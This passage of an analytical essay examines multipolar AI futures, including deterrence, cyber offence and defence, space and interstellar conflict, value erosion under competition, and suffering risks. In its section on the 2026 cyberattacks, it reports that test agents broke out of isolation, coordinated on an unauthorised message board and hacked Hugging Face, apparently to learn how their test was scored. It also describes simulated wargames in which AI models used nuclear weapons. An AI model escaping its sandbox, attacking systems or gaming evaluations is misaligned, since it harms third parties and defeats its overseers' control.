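Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal, which adds agreed steps of escalation, regular talks and inspections. They also reject most comparisons with nuclear deterrence. A saboteur acts before the danger arrives, so it doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. That is a fair answer to part of the criticism, but a saboteur who waits for certainty may be too late, while a government with secure submarines can wait until it is certain that an attack has happened.

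Even a credible threat may not bring restraint. In the nuclear crises that Kenneth Payne simulated with AI models for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude was the most likely to carry out its threats. When two copies of Claude played each other, they were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and one had won by the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2, whose threats were also credible, first used nuclear weapons on the sixth turn and went on playing for 40. Two copies of Gemini, whose threats were not credible, used them on the first turn. These pairings are far too few to establish a rule, but they fit an old criticism of deterrence theory, that being believed can make a player bolder.

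*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. The United States and China may both meet that condition today, but neither has much reason to ensure that it still does in five years.

### The cyberattacks of 2026

A real attack in July 2026 gives some evidence of what AI can do to other people's computers. OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test was scored.

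The incident shows that groups of AI agents can carry out a serious break-in that no human ordered. It also bears on the dispute over attribution. According to OpenAI's own report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI did not discover until the 20th that its agents were probably responsible. A foreign government without access to OpenAI's records might have taken much longer to identify the source, or blamed the wrong country.

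The attack on Hugging Face is weak evidence about conquest, because the target was a company rather than an army, and it detected the attack within days. A conqueror would have to disable several powers' weapons and AI systems almost simultaneously, including backups and offline machines, and keep them disabled while it took control. The incident is also weak evidence of how an equally capable AI would perform as the defender. Pruet and colleagues list how much cheaper AI will make cyberattacks among the important questions that AI companies still have to answer.

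Even a long run of successful attacks would not settle which side AI helps in the end. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that as both sides invest more, the advantage can go first to the attacker and then to the defender. Suppose a system contains ten hidden flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender has missed:

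| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

At first, better tools mostly help the attacker, because the defender still misses most of the flaws. As the tools improve further, the defender finds and fixes nearly everything. Nobody knows which row describes the world's important computer systems in 2026. The example also favours defenders, since it assumes they search as early as attackers do and repair every flaw immediately. A power station may run the same software for 20 years, and its operators can be deceived however good the software is.

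### A weapon that many can use

Some weapons are too destructive to help anyone conquer the world but could still ruin it. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far, people have drawn beneficial and mixed inventions, but never a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He hypothesised that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world escapes its present condition of weak policing, weak global governance and widely varying motives.

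Bostrom's best-known example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home from common materials. That world is dangerous because so many people would have the weapon. He also described a world with a safe first strike, in which a few powerful states could each destroy the others' weapons and would have strong reasons to do so. Two states would be enough to make that world dangerous.

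If each of *n* actors has an independent probability *p* of using a ruinous weapon in a given year, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With five powers, a 1 in 500 chance for each would keep the total below 1% a year. With a million people, each person's chance would have to be below about 1 in 100 million to stay under the same limit.

Additional rival powers therefore make conquest harder but ruin more likely, because a ruinous weapon needs only one user. The risk of ruin depends on how many actors can use the weapon without anyone stopping them. Five powers that each policed their own territory perfectly would count as five actors, but if their policing was imperfect, there might be billions.

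The hypothesis doesn't imply that such a weapon exists, and people have found defences against many dangerous inventions. Buterin's estimates for airborne disease suggest that even engineered plagues need not be black balls. But his estimates are for buildings already equipped with defences, which may not help if the weapon arrives before they are installed.

### Keeping rivals on the ground

A power that couldn't disarm its rivals might still dominate them by keeping them out of space and claiming the resources there. The podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (Forethought, 2026) discusses whether the United States could do this. One of its premises is that SpaceX could give the country around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

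The United States already has a large lead in space launch. *Key Takeaways from “Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market”*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, ranks it first in launches, mass sent into orbit and number of satellites. SpaceX carries out more than five in six American launches. But China has several rocket builders. The venture capital firm a16z counts 14 organisations that successfully launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025, of which six were Chinese and four American.

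To stop a rival's rockets in flight, the United States could use interceptors in orbit, like those it plans for its Golden Dome missile defence. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes and spends most of that time out of range of any given launch site. If an interceptor could hit any rocket within 500 kilometres of the point below it, it would cover about 1/650 of the Earth's surface. Keeping one within range of every possible launch site would take about 650 evenly spaced interceptors, and stopping ten rockets launched together would take ten times as many.

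Such a system would work better against a space programme than against a nuclear attack. Suppose it stops 90% of rockets. A state with 300 nuclear missiles could still hit its enemy with 30, which should be enough to deter an attack. A state trying to build factories in orbit would lose nine cargoes out of ten and have to keep launching for years. A workshop summary from CGSR (2025), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, accepts that Golden Dome cannot fully protect the American homeland. But an imperfect defence becomes more useful after a first strike. If the United States had destroyed 270 of the 300 missiles on the ground, only three of the remaining 30 would get through.

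Rivals could fight back by jamming or hacking the satellites, blinding them with lasers from the ground, or attacking American launch sites. Destroying a satellite is also easier than putting one into orbit, because a missile can hit it without reaching orbital speed. Enough collisions could fill low orbits with debris and make them hard for anyone to use. A rival that expected to be excluded permanently might start a preventive war before the interceptors were ready.

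Avi Parrack, who appears in the Forethought episode with Tom Davidson, expects the United States to build the ability to shut others out and then hold back from using it. That would still leave other countries dependent on American restraint. The ability might not last long either, because blocking launches from Earth would not stop a rival that could already make most of what it needed from material on the Moon or the asteroids.

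### Distance between the stars

If several powers did reach other stars, distance would give each of them time to defend itself. The nearest star is 4.2 light years away. A weapon sent there at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to arrive, but light from its launch would take only 4.2 years, so defenders who saw the launch would have nearly 38 years to prepare. If the weapon travelled at 99% of the speed of light, they would have about two weeks.

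An invading fleet would also have to slow down on arrival, then fight with only what it had brought against defenders who had the energy of a whole star. A weapon meant only to destroy doesn't have to slow down, and a planet can't move out of its way. A one-kilogram object moving at a tenth of the speed of light has about as much energy as 100 kilotons of TNT, several times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

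A Dyson swarm, a collection of separate structures that together capture most of a star's light, would be much harder to hit. A habitat that changed its speed by one metre per second just after the launch would be more than a million kilometres from its predicted position 42 years later. If nothing travels faster than light and no weapon spreads by itself, these advantages could let a divided galaxy last, as in Yudkowsky's example of the captive minds.

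Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, challenges the second assumption. He lists ten dangers that might destroy a civilisation spread across a whole galaxy, and gives his best guesses of how likely each is to be possible and to be that destructive. Three of them could serve as weapons whose effects spread from star to star:

| Weapon | What physics must allow | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would destroy a galactic civilisation |
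|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that copy themselves and attack every settlement they find | Nothing new | 100% | 75% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | Strange matter is the more stable form | 20% | 80% |
| Vacuum decay, an expanding bubble that destroys all matter | Empty space is not in its most stable state, and a device could trigger the change | 50% | 100% |

Defenders would have some chance against self-copying machines and strange matter. They could build self-copying machines of their own, and Stone thinks a very advanced civilisation could probably repel strange matter. Vacuum decay is the strongest case for his view, since the bubble would expand at the speed of light and no warning could arrive before it. But it is far from certain that anyone could cause vacuum decay. Piet Hut and Martin Rees pointed out in 1983 that cosmic rays have collided at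 much higher energies than particle accelerators produce, and the universe has survived. A device designed to cause vacuum decay might still do something that cosmic rays do not.

In the comments on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, readers disagreed with Stone about the physics. One thought a civilisation with even a single Dyson swarm would be almost invulnerable unless present physics is badly wrong. Another suggested that backups in many places could restore anything a local disaster destroyed. Stone replied that nearly all the dangers on his list either spread by themselves or have unlimited range.

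A further comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* proposed that ships flying apart at nearly the speed of light would eventually be safe from any disaster behind them. Speed alone would not save them from vacuum decay, because a bubble expanding at the speed of light would take 10,000 years to catch a ship that had a 100-light-year head start and was moving at 99% of that speed. The accelerating expansion of the universe might save them if they got far enough away. Nothing that leaves the Earth today can reach a galaxy more than about 17 billion light years away. If the acceleration continues, our small group of galaxies will be cut off from the others in 100 to 150 billion years. Until then, its inhabitants would remain within reach of one another's worst weapons.

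If even one such weapon works, each additional settlement adds to the danger. Stone argues that if each actor has any chance above zero of using it, its use becomes nearly certain with enough actors and enough time. He considers a wish to end suffering across the galaxy the most likely motive. He gives no yearly figure, but for a million independent settlements to have an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance of each one using the weapon would have to be below about 1 in 1.4 trillion.

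This assumes that the settlements decide independently and that the risk never falls towards zero. The settlements might instead all run copies of one carefully tested AI system that would never build such a weapon. Then a million settlements might be hardly more dangerous than one. Stone thinks an effective system of government may have to exist before the first ships leave, because messages between distant colonies would take years or centuries to arrive.

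## How competition changes what the powers value

Even if no power conquers another, rivalry could change what the powers do with their resources. Value erosion happens when powers lose what they care about because spending on it puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Powers that spend little on their values may outgrow the rest until they own most of the world. A power may also give up its values to avoid falling behind. Or all the powers may waste resources in a race that each would rather end.

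Value erosion is a different problem from people losing their place in the economy, because AI systems could do all the work while human values still directed them. In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the example of parents who hire a guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but the parents' values direct it. Carlsmith is confident that human labour will be uncompetitive in the long run, and asked whether good values would be too. By good values he meant, roughly, concern for things like consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and the protection of the weak.

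### Selection among powers

Suppose that some powers spend part of their income on things they value and grow by 9% a year, while others reinvest everything and grow by 10%. The spenders start with 99% of the world's resources. Each year the ratio of reinvestors' resources to spenders' is multiplied by 1.10/1.09, so the two groups draw level after ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.09), or about 503 years:

| Years | Share held by powers that reinvest everything |
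|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 100 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 14% |
| 500 | 49% |
| 700 | 86% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

No power in this example loses a war or changes its values. The spenders get richer every year, but their share of total wealth shrinks, which matters if resources are finite or if safety depends on relative strength.

However, one star could not power growth at these rates for 500 years. If energy use grew in step with output, the powers would need all of the sun's light after about 350 years, when the reinvestors would hold about a fifth of the total. If growth stopped there and every power kept what it had, erosion by this route would stop too. If both groups grew proportionally faster, they would reach the limit sooner, so the reinvestors would still hold about a fifth.

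Selection could go on for much longer if powers spread to other stars. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models a wave of settlers who send out small ships called seeds. A seed that reaches an empty star grows into a colony, which launches more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights, so each star goes to whoever arrives first. If a colony has *R* units of resources for seeds, each seed takes *C* units, and *A* seeds must set out for one to survive the trip, then each successful seed leads to *R*/(*C* × *A*) successors at the front of the wave.

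Suppose each seed leaves five successors on average. Some colonies could launch sooner or build faster ships, accept two successors instead of five, and still pull ahead of the others. Their descendants could make the same trade until each seed leaves only one successor on average. By then, the settlers are putting everything beyond bare replacement into staying in front. They would also give up a great deal for sturdier ships. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a trip, doubling its resistance to damage raises the odds to about one in a million, so the sturdier seed is worth a million plain ones.

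Hanson concluded that settlers at the frontier would come to care mainly about whatever keeps them there. They would use up the resources that support fast growth and leave those that take longer to exploit mostly untouched. His argument holds only if colonies are independent and their values vary or can change. The wave of settlement must also have travelled far enough for selection to work, so the argument offers little evidence about what happens near home.

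It also leaves room for other values behind the frontier. Slower settlers could follow and use what the first wave had left. By Hanson's figures, a second wave from the same origin would reach about half the volume of the first if it moved at 79% of the speed. He said that neglecting these slower waves was perhaps the most serious gap in the paper.

Property rights could change the result, but only if someone could enforce them. Hanson wrote in a March 1998 email that the cost of catching settlers who slip ahead of the wave rises roughly exponentially with their lead. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) argued that the mix of "personalities" among humanity's descendants will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. If they don't coordinate, Hanson expected ordinary biological selection to determine the mix.

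Bostrom was more concerned with selection among the minds inside a society. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he imagined digital minds that copy themselves and compete for work. Those that spend time on hobbies or enjoyment lose out to those that only work. Humour and music may have helped our ancestors show off their abilities, but a digital mind could prove its own with a test. Minds might also replace their parts one at a time with more efficient standard modules until nothing conscious remained. Bostrom claimed that a civilisation could go on producing complex technology after losing every being whose welfare matters. He argued that under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits selection favours.

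### Pressure to give up costly values

In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander argued that when competition rewards one thing, a competitor will sooner or later find a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else it values. The others must then do the same or lose. Once they all have, their relative positions are the same as before and all of them are worse off.

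Japan in the 19th century is a partial example. Many of the samurai who overthrew the shogun's government in 1868 had wanted to expel foreigners and protect the old order. Within ten years the new government had copied Western armies, introduced conscription and abolished the samurai's stipends and their right to wear swords. Japan kept its independence, but the samurai lost their way of life. Many Japanese considered the change an improvement, so losing a value under pressure isn't always bad.

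How long a power can spend on its values before it comes under this pressure depends on the balance of attack and defence. Suppose two powers start out equal, one grows by 9% a year and the other by 10%, and the slower one is safe as long as it has at least half of its rival's strength. It can keep spending on its values for about 76 years. After that, it has to reinvest everything for as long as its rival does to stay at half. If defence is strong enough that a tenth of its rival's strength keeps it safe, the slower power can keep spending for about 252 years.

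Such a power might at first cut its spending without changing its aims. But if it reinvests for centuries, the officials and AI systems that run it may come to value growth for its own sake. Carlsmith considers this a general risk, because a competitor that values strength for its own sake is less tempted to divert resources to anything else.

### Races that nobody wants

Alexander also used an example in which the competitors all keep their aims. A thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so without filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month to run, and if every farm uses one, they all earn $700. A farm that then switches off its filter saves $300 and loses only $1, so it earns $999 while the others earn $699. Every owner is therefore tempted to do the same.

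Arms races can have this structure. If two equal powers each spend 40% of their output on weapons, they may be no safer than if each spent 10%. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such cases because both sides want to stop, and better technology may help them make binding agreements. He criticises Alexander's essay for not clearly separating these cases from ones in which one side benefits from the competition. An agreement can help all the fish farmers, but a rival that is winning has little to gain from one.

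*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes several stories in which AI leads to human extinction and no single person or machine is the cause. In one, companies automate their management and trade more and more with each other. Eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from businesses outside it. Competition keeps each company producing as fast as it can, and together they use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinkable water.

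The outcome of a robust agent-agnostic process depends little on which agents carry it out. If one company in the web slows down, another takes over its customers and role. Critch's collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert said that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than the choices of particular firms do. On this view, giving each company's AI good instructions isn't enough.

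Paul Christiano asked about a company that is fully automated and trades in the same network, but whose AI really does serve its shareholders. At what point would it use its resources against their interests? This is a good objection to any version of Critch's story in which owners lose what their companies earn. It is weaker against damage that everyone shares, since the owners of the fish farms can receive all the profits they are entitled to and still ruin the lake. Critch's story is therefore most plausible where the network destroys something that nobody owns.

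### Growing now and spending later

A power that values more than growth can still reinvest everything now and spend later. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) set out the general idea that for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can use an analogous one to gain similar influence. He meant flexible influence, which its holder can later use for any purpose.

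The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In some games, such as noughts and crosses, an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. They can't both win, so the second player has no winning strategy. In Christiano's version, people hold 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds the rest. If the people formed 99 groups, each as effective as the AI, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI.

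The reply is strong in the example of 9% and 10% growth. If the spenders reinvested everything for 500 years, they would still own 99% of the world's resources and be 96 times as rich as if they had spent along the way.

In the discussion below Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that the assumption is better understood as a goal, since people would have to make it true. Dai, Carlsmith and others have suggested many ways in which it could fail:

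- **Impatience.** People want good lives for themselves and their children, so they may refuse to wait. Christiano thinks this gives a more patient AI only a one-time advantage. Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could cost humanity much of the future's potential value.
- **Bad judgement.** An AI that defers to its owner's mistakes may do worse than one that pursues its own goals without a human owner. Christiano's answer is that the owner can simply ask it to gather flexible influence. But he worries that people will hand resources to unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.
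- **Forbidden methods.** A power may refuse to lie, steal or break treaties. The most competitive methods might also involve suffering or tyranny, which a good power would count as a cost and its rival might not.
- **Something fragile to protect.** An AI can threaten to kill humans, who may have no equally frightening threat to make in return. It could survive in conditions that would kill them.
- **Guarding against drift.** A power that cares what its successors will value has to check them before giving them control. One that doesn't care can skip the checks.
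- **Too little time to think.** If the first ships to leave claim the most territory, a power that stops to consider what it wants may arrive late.
- **Persuasion.** Some values may be easier to spread than others, whatever their merits.

Of these failures, a lasting gap in growth rates is much more dangerous to the majority than a one-time loss, even a large one. If the powers that start with 99% of resources lost half of them once, they would still have 98% of what remained, and they would keep that share if they then grew as fast as everyone else. But if they grew 9.9% a year while the others grew 10%, the others would draw level after about 5,000 years, if growth continued that long.

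Many things that people value also don't need a constant share of income. Suppose a power with 100 units grows by 10% a year but spends 1 unit annually on keeping its people safe and comfortable. Its growth is 9% in the first year, as in the earlier example. But if it keeps spending only 1 unit a year, its growth rate rises towards 10%, and it ends up only 10% smaller than if it had spent nothing. If it instead spent a tenth of its growth every year, it would eventually be a tiny fraction of the size it could have reached. Competition therefore does much more damage to values that can absorb unlimited resources, such as creating as many happy people as possible, unless their holders are willing to wait before spending on them.

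Waiting helps a power only if it can eventually stop reinvesting safely. If a rival never slows down and attack is easier than defence, a patient power may keep reinvesting forever and never get what it was saving for. The strategy-stealing assumption does not by itself guarantee that it will ever be safe to stop.

### Powers that only want to grow

Carlsmith thinks the hardest rivals to deal with would be "locusts", his name for powers that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Most other rivals want resources for some further purpose. A machine that wants to make paperclips, for example, would gladly agree to a slower race that left more metal for paperclips. A locust has no such reason to agree, because it wants to burn resources quickly.

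A locust might also use up an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. No saver would do that, whether it planned to live in the galaxy or turn it into paperclips. If both sides leave from the same place at the same time, the locust reaches every distant galaxy first, so even a slight difference in speed could decide who owns nearly everything.

Whether such a trade exists depends on how much speed a power gains from extra resources. Carl Shulman has argued that spreading happiness to the stars is little harder than just spreading, and the energy requirements support him. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to half the speed of light takes about 1.4 × 10²² joules of kinetic energy. Even if 99% of the energy were wasted, a million of these ships would need only about an hour of the sun's output. A power could send out its ships and still have billions of years of sunlight to use for what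 it values.

Because nothing can travel faster than light, there is a limit to how much time a locust can save by burning more resources. A ship at 99.9% of the speed of light takes only about 0.9% less time to cover the same distance than one at 99%. That saves about two weeks on a trip to the nearest star, and a slower power could make up the difference by leaving two weeks earlier. On a trip of a billion light years, it saves about nine million years. The advantage would therefore matter most for distant galaxies, although Hanson's point about sturdier ships suggests that resources can improve more than speed.

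The slower power also has to keep what it reaches. One reader of Carlsmith's talk saw about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and so estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this. If attack has the advantage, other powers would have to build weapons to match the locusts', and the locusts would not want to end that arms race.

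Carlsmith also admits that the example is slightly unfair, because he could pick the most troublesome of all possible rivals. No known power wants only to consume. The danger would come from someone deliberately building such a system, or from competition gradually favoring powers with a stronger desire to grow. He thinks the best futures would probably require limits on locust-like powers, though the control needed to enforce them frightens him too.

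### Whether competition can create good values

Millidge drew a more hopeful conclusion in a talk he published in January 2026. Plankton compete fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced all the others. One reason is that an organism with a limited supply of energy can't be good at everything. Another is frequency-dependent selection. As a species becomes more common, others gain more by evolving to eat it, infect it or avoid it, so its success creates openings for different species.

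This probably carries over to AI in part. A common AI design would attract attackers who specialised in exploiting its flaws, and rivals could do well by being different. But AI can copy itself much faster than a plankton species can spread, so a better design might replace most others before anyone found its weakness. Variety also doesn't protect any particular value. All the different plankton in an ocean evolved to survive and reproduce, and a world of competing AIs could similarly contain many kinds of factory but no music.

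Millidge's argument about human values is stronger. People became capable of friendship, fairness and love through competition, largely because groups that cooperate can defeat individuals who don't. Anger at cheats helps keep cooperation going, and moral rules such as "don't steal" sum up long experience of what works in a form children can learn. Other social animals have simpler versions of these drives. Millidge reasons that AI systems under similar pressures might develop values that people would recognise.

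A standard calculation shows when cooperating is in a power's interest. Suppose two powers each gain 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. A power that cheats a cooperating partner gains 5, but the partner then cheats in every later round. The cheater gains 2 extra points now but loses 2 in each later round, so a power does at least as well by cooperating if the chance of another round is always at least one half. AI powers that expected to last for thousands of years, remembered every betrayal and could inspect one another's software would have better reasons to cooperate than most humans do.

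The calculation also implies that a selfish power has no reason to cooperate with a partner that is too weak to punish cheating or has nothing to offer. Humans, for example, cooperate mostly with other humans and keep billions of animals on farms. Evolution produced parental love, but it also produced wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive. Millidge himself accepts that competition doesn't reliably produce goodness, and that cooperation among AIs might not include humans or lead to values that people would call good.

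He listed several conditions that made human values useful but might not hold for AI. People need honesty partly because they can't read one another's minds, and they follow simple rules, such as not stealing, partly because they can't calculate the consequences of every theft. An AI that could inspect its partners and work out exactly when cheating would benefit it might cooperate almost all the time without anything like a conscience.

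Copying makes the largest difference to what the powers value. Kindness helps humans with different interests live together, but copies that share a goal can work together as cells do in a body, without needing to be treated fairly. A power made of such copies might need to bargain with other powers but have no use for friendship among its own copies. Millidge expects that minds could merge in this way into much larger "super-minds", perhaps with shared values broad enough to attract others.

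He also expects a new form of cancer, in which a copy starts to reproduce for its own benefit. If one copy in a million did this and its descendants doubled every day while the rest stayed the same, they would equal the other copies in number after 20 days. Human families change much more slowly. A power could stop such a copy by controlling which programs its computers run. Selection would then be more like a farmer breeding animals than competition in the wild. The AI's values would depend on what the power rewarded, and a power under pressure from rivals would be tempted to reward productivity above everything else.

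Carlsmith also doubts that a world shaped by unlimited competition would be empty. Its inhabitants would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, they would be conscious too. If consciousness uses extra resources and isn't needed, as in Bostrom's story of minds made from modules, competition would tend to remove it. Nobody knows which is true, and even conscious minds might have bad lives.

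Of the values people care about, cooperation between powers of similar strength therefore seems the most likely to survive the change from humans to AI. Curiosity might survive too, since exploring is useful. Competition gives much less support to concern for the weak, and beauty and leisure would survive only if they used few resources.

### Whether fixed values would end the drift

Powers might try to prevent value erosion by using AI to preserve their present aims, as *AGI and Lock-in* describes. An equation that the American scientist George Price published in 1970 helps to show what this would achieve. Let *z* measure how much a power cares about something, and let *w* be the factor by which its resources grow in a year. If larger powers count for more in the averages, the average of *z* changes by

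Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

where *w̄* is the average growth factor, Cov is the covariance and E is the average. The covariance term is selection, and it is negative when powers that care more grow more slowly. The other term is the effect of powers changing their own values, by Δ*z*. Fixing every power's values makes Δ*z* zero but leaves selection as it was.

The example of 9% and 10% growth assumed that each group's values stay fixed. Selection is very slow at first, with the spenders' share falling by less than a hundredth of a percentage point a year. By the time the groups are equal in size, it is falling by almost a quarter of a point a year. A government that looked only at the first few decades might think it had no problem.

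Fixed values would preserve the starting mix only if all the powers also grew at the same rate or agreed to keep their shares constant. And that mix might not be worth preserving. If the governments of 1700 had been able to fix their values, several would have made their support for slavery permanent. A cruel power would also keep its aims, and nobody could persuade it to change.

What a power makes permanent also affects how well it competes. A power that permanently committed to spending a tenth of its growth on art every year would shrink relative to its rivals. One that made only its love of art permanent, and left the timing open, could reinvest while competition lasted and spend on art once growth had slowed and its defences were secure. But it would have to make sure that the AI systems managing its savings still valued art by then.

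## What the cruellest power would do with its share

A lasting peace between the powers would also protect a cruel one, which could use its whole share of the world's resources to make others suffer. Yudkowsky's captive minds are an extreme case, but even cruelty on a much smaller scale would make it doubtful whether the peace was worth having.

Fanatical regimes rule few people today, which limits the harm they can do. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that holding only a small share of the world's resources might not limit that harm in the far future, because fanatics who permanently held even 1% of the universe could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. One percent of the sun's output is about 20 million times the energy of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A power that used it to run digital minds could have far more victims than the number of people who have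 ever lived.

Researchers call dangers of this kind suffering risks, or s-risks. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) argued that these risks are comparable to human extinction in severity and probability, and that superintelligent AI could either cause or prevent such suffering.

### Why a power would cause suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts these risks by origin. Somebody may intend the suffering, it may be a side effect of pursuing another large goal, or it may arise in nature without anyone's involvement.

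*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* contrasts two kinds of people who intend suffering. Sadists enjoy inflicting pain, while fanatics may believe it is morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers, who may include everyone who doesn't share their ideology.

Hitler seems to have been both. After the 1944 attempt on his life, he had the plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed, and according to Albert Speer, he watched the film over and over. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) use cases like this to describe what they call malevolence, a combination of sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and a readiness to manipulate others. They worry that a ruler with these traits and very advanced technology could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale.

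A fanatic can be cruel without enjoying it. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. Most people want some punishment for its own sake, but only for serious wrongdoers and only up to a point, and a fanatical ideology can remove both limits.

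Suffering can also be a by-product of something a power wants. A power might keep digital workers in misery, for example, because they produced more that way. The essay on fanaticism leaves factory farming out of its count of atrocities, but calls it arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time because it kills hundreds of billions of animals a year, though few farmers hate their animals. If animal suffering counts, most large states already tolerate great suffering for cheap food. A power that treated digital minds the same way might seem quite ordinary to its citizens.

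These motives also differ in how much harm a power would do with more resources. A sadist might always want more victims. By-product suffering grows with the economy that causes it, though it could end if painless methods became cheaper. A power that wanted only to punish the guilty might need few resources. If it condemned 1% of the people alive today, about 80 million, and could run each as a digital mind on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses, it would need 1.6 gigawatts, about the output of one large nuclear power station.

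### How likely a cruel power is

No one has a good estimate of how likely a cruel AI power is, and most of the evidence concerns human rulers. Althaus and Baumann list many dictators who seem to have had malevolent traits, including Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot. They argue that personality mattered as well as ideology, since Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's beliefs but did much less harm.

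This evidence has several problems. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who caused great harm. Power may make people crueller, and a lawless regime may reward rulers who are ready to murder their friends. Althaus and Baumann themselves say there is "fairly weak" evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broader dangers, such as great-power war and global totalitarianism.

The historical evidence on fanaticism looks stronger. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts it as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. The essay attributes 69% of all deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors and less than 3% to democracies. Its authors acknowledge that they are not historians and that many of the classifications are debatable.

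One dispute in the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* shows how much depends on those classifications. A doctoral student in sociology from Indonesia pointed out that Western powers presented liberal democracy as a universal ideal while encouraging the massacres there in 1965 and 1966, which killed between 500,000 and a million people. A co-author of the essay agreed about the American role but attributed the killing largely to fanatical anti-communism. That may be right, but if an ideology counts as fanatical whenever its followers kill on this scale, fanaticism is linked to atrocity partly by definition, and the link does little to help identify a dangerous power beforehand.

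The most direct evidence about people's wishes comes from a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, described in the same essay. The analysis covered the 1,084 who met the criteria for inclusion. One statement was that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11–14% agreed with this, separately chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1% of humanity deserved this. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19–25% did.

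These figures are alarming, but they don't show how many people would build a hell. The questions were abstract, many participants contradicted themselves, and people paid to answer online surveys often click through them quickly. The analysis also left out almost two-thirds of the participants. If none of them held the view, the rates would be roughly a third as high. According to the essay, no serious theologian seems ever to have proposed using technology to create a hell, and most would probably call the idea blasphemous.

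Few people with such views control a state. The essay names only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly governed by fanatical ideologies, and together they produce about 0.5% of world output. It also estimates, very roughly, that 500 million to a billion people hold fanatical views. The danger they pose depends mainly on whether any of them gain control of a leading AI project.

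Better AI would not necessarily make a cruel ruler kinder. An obedient system would help Stalin as readily as anyone else. Some researchers hope that AI could instead do what its owner would want after learning more and thinking longer, but this might not make a religious fanatic's wishes any kinder. He may regard any change to a revealed truth as heresy, and the person he wishes he were may be more zealous than he is now.

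Sotala and Gloor's comparison with extinction is therefore a judgement that no available data can confirm. The probabilities in the rest of this section are illustrations.

### A cruel tenth or a one-in-ten chance of a cruel ruler

Suppose ten powers each hold a tenth of the world's resources. Nine are decent, and a world run entirely by any one of them would be worth +1. A world run entirely by the tenth would be worth −*k*, where *k* measures how bad its cruelty is. If each power adds value in proportion to its resources, the divided world is worth 0.9 − 0.1*k*.

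Suppose instead that one power takes over, and each is equally likely to do so. The world then has a 90% chance of being worth +1 and a 10% chance of being worth −*k*, so its expected value is also 0.9 − 0.1*k*. Both options are worse than an empty world if *k* is above 9. A larger *k* makes both worse by the same amount, so thinking that cruelty is extremely bad is not by itself a reason to prefer either.

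The two options spread the danger very differently, however. Suppose nobody knows which powers will turn out to be cruel, and each independently has a 5% chance:

| | Ten equal powers | One ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one cruel domain | 40% | 5% |
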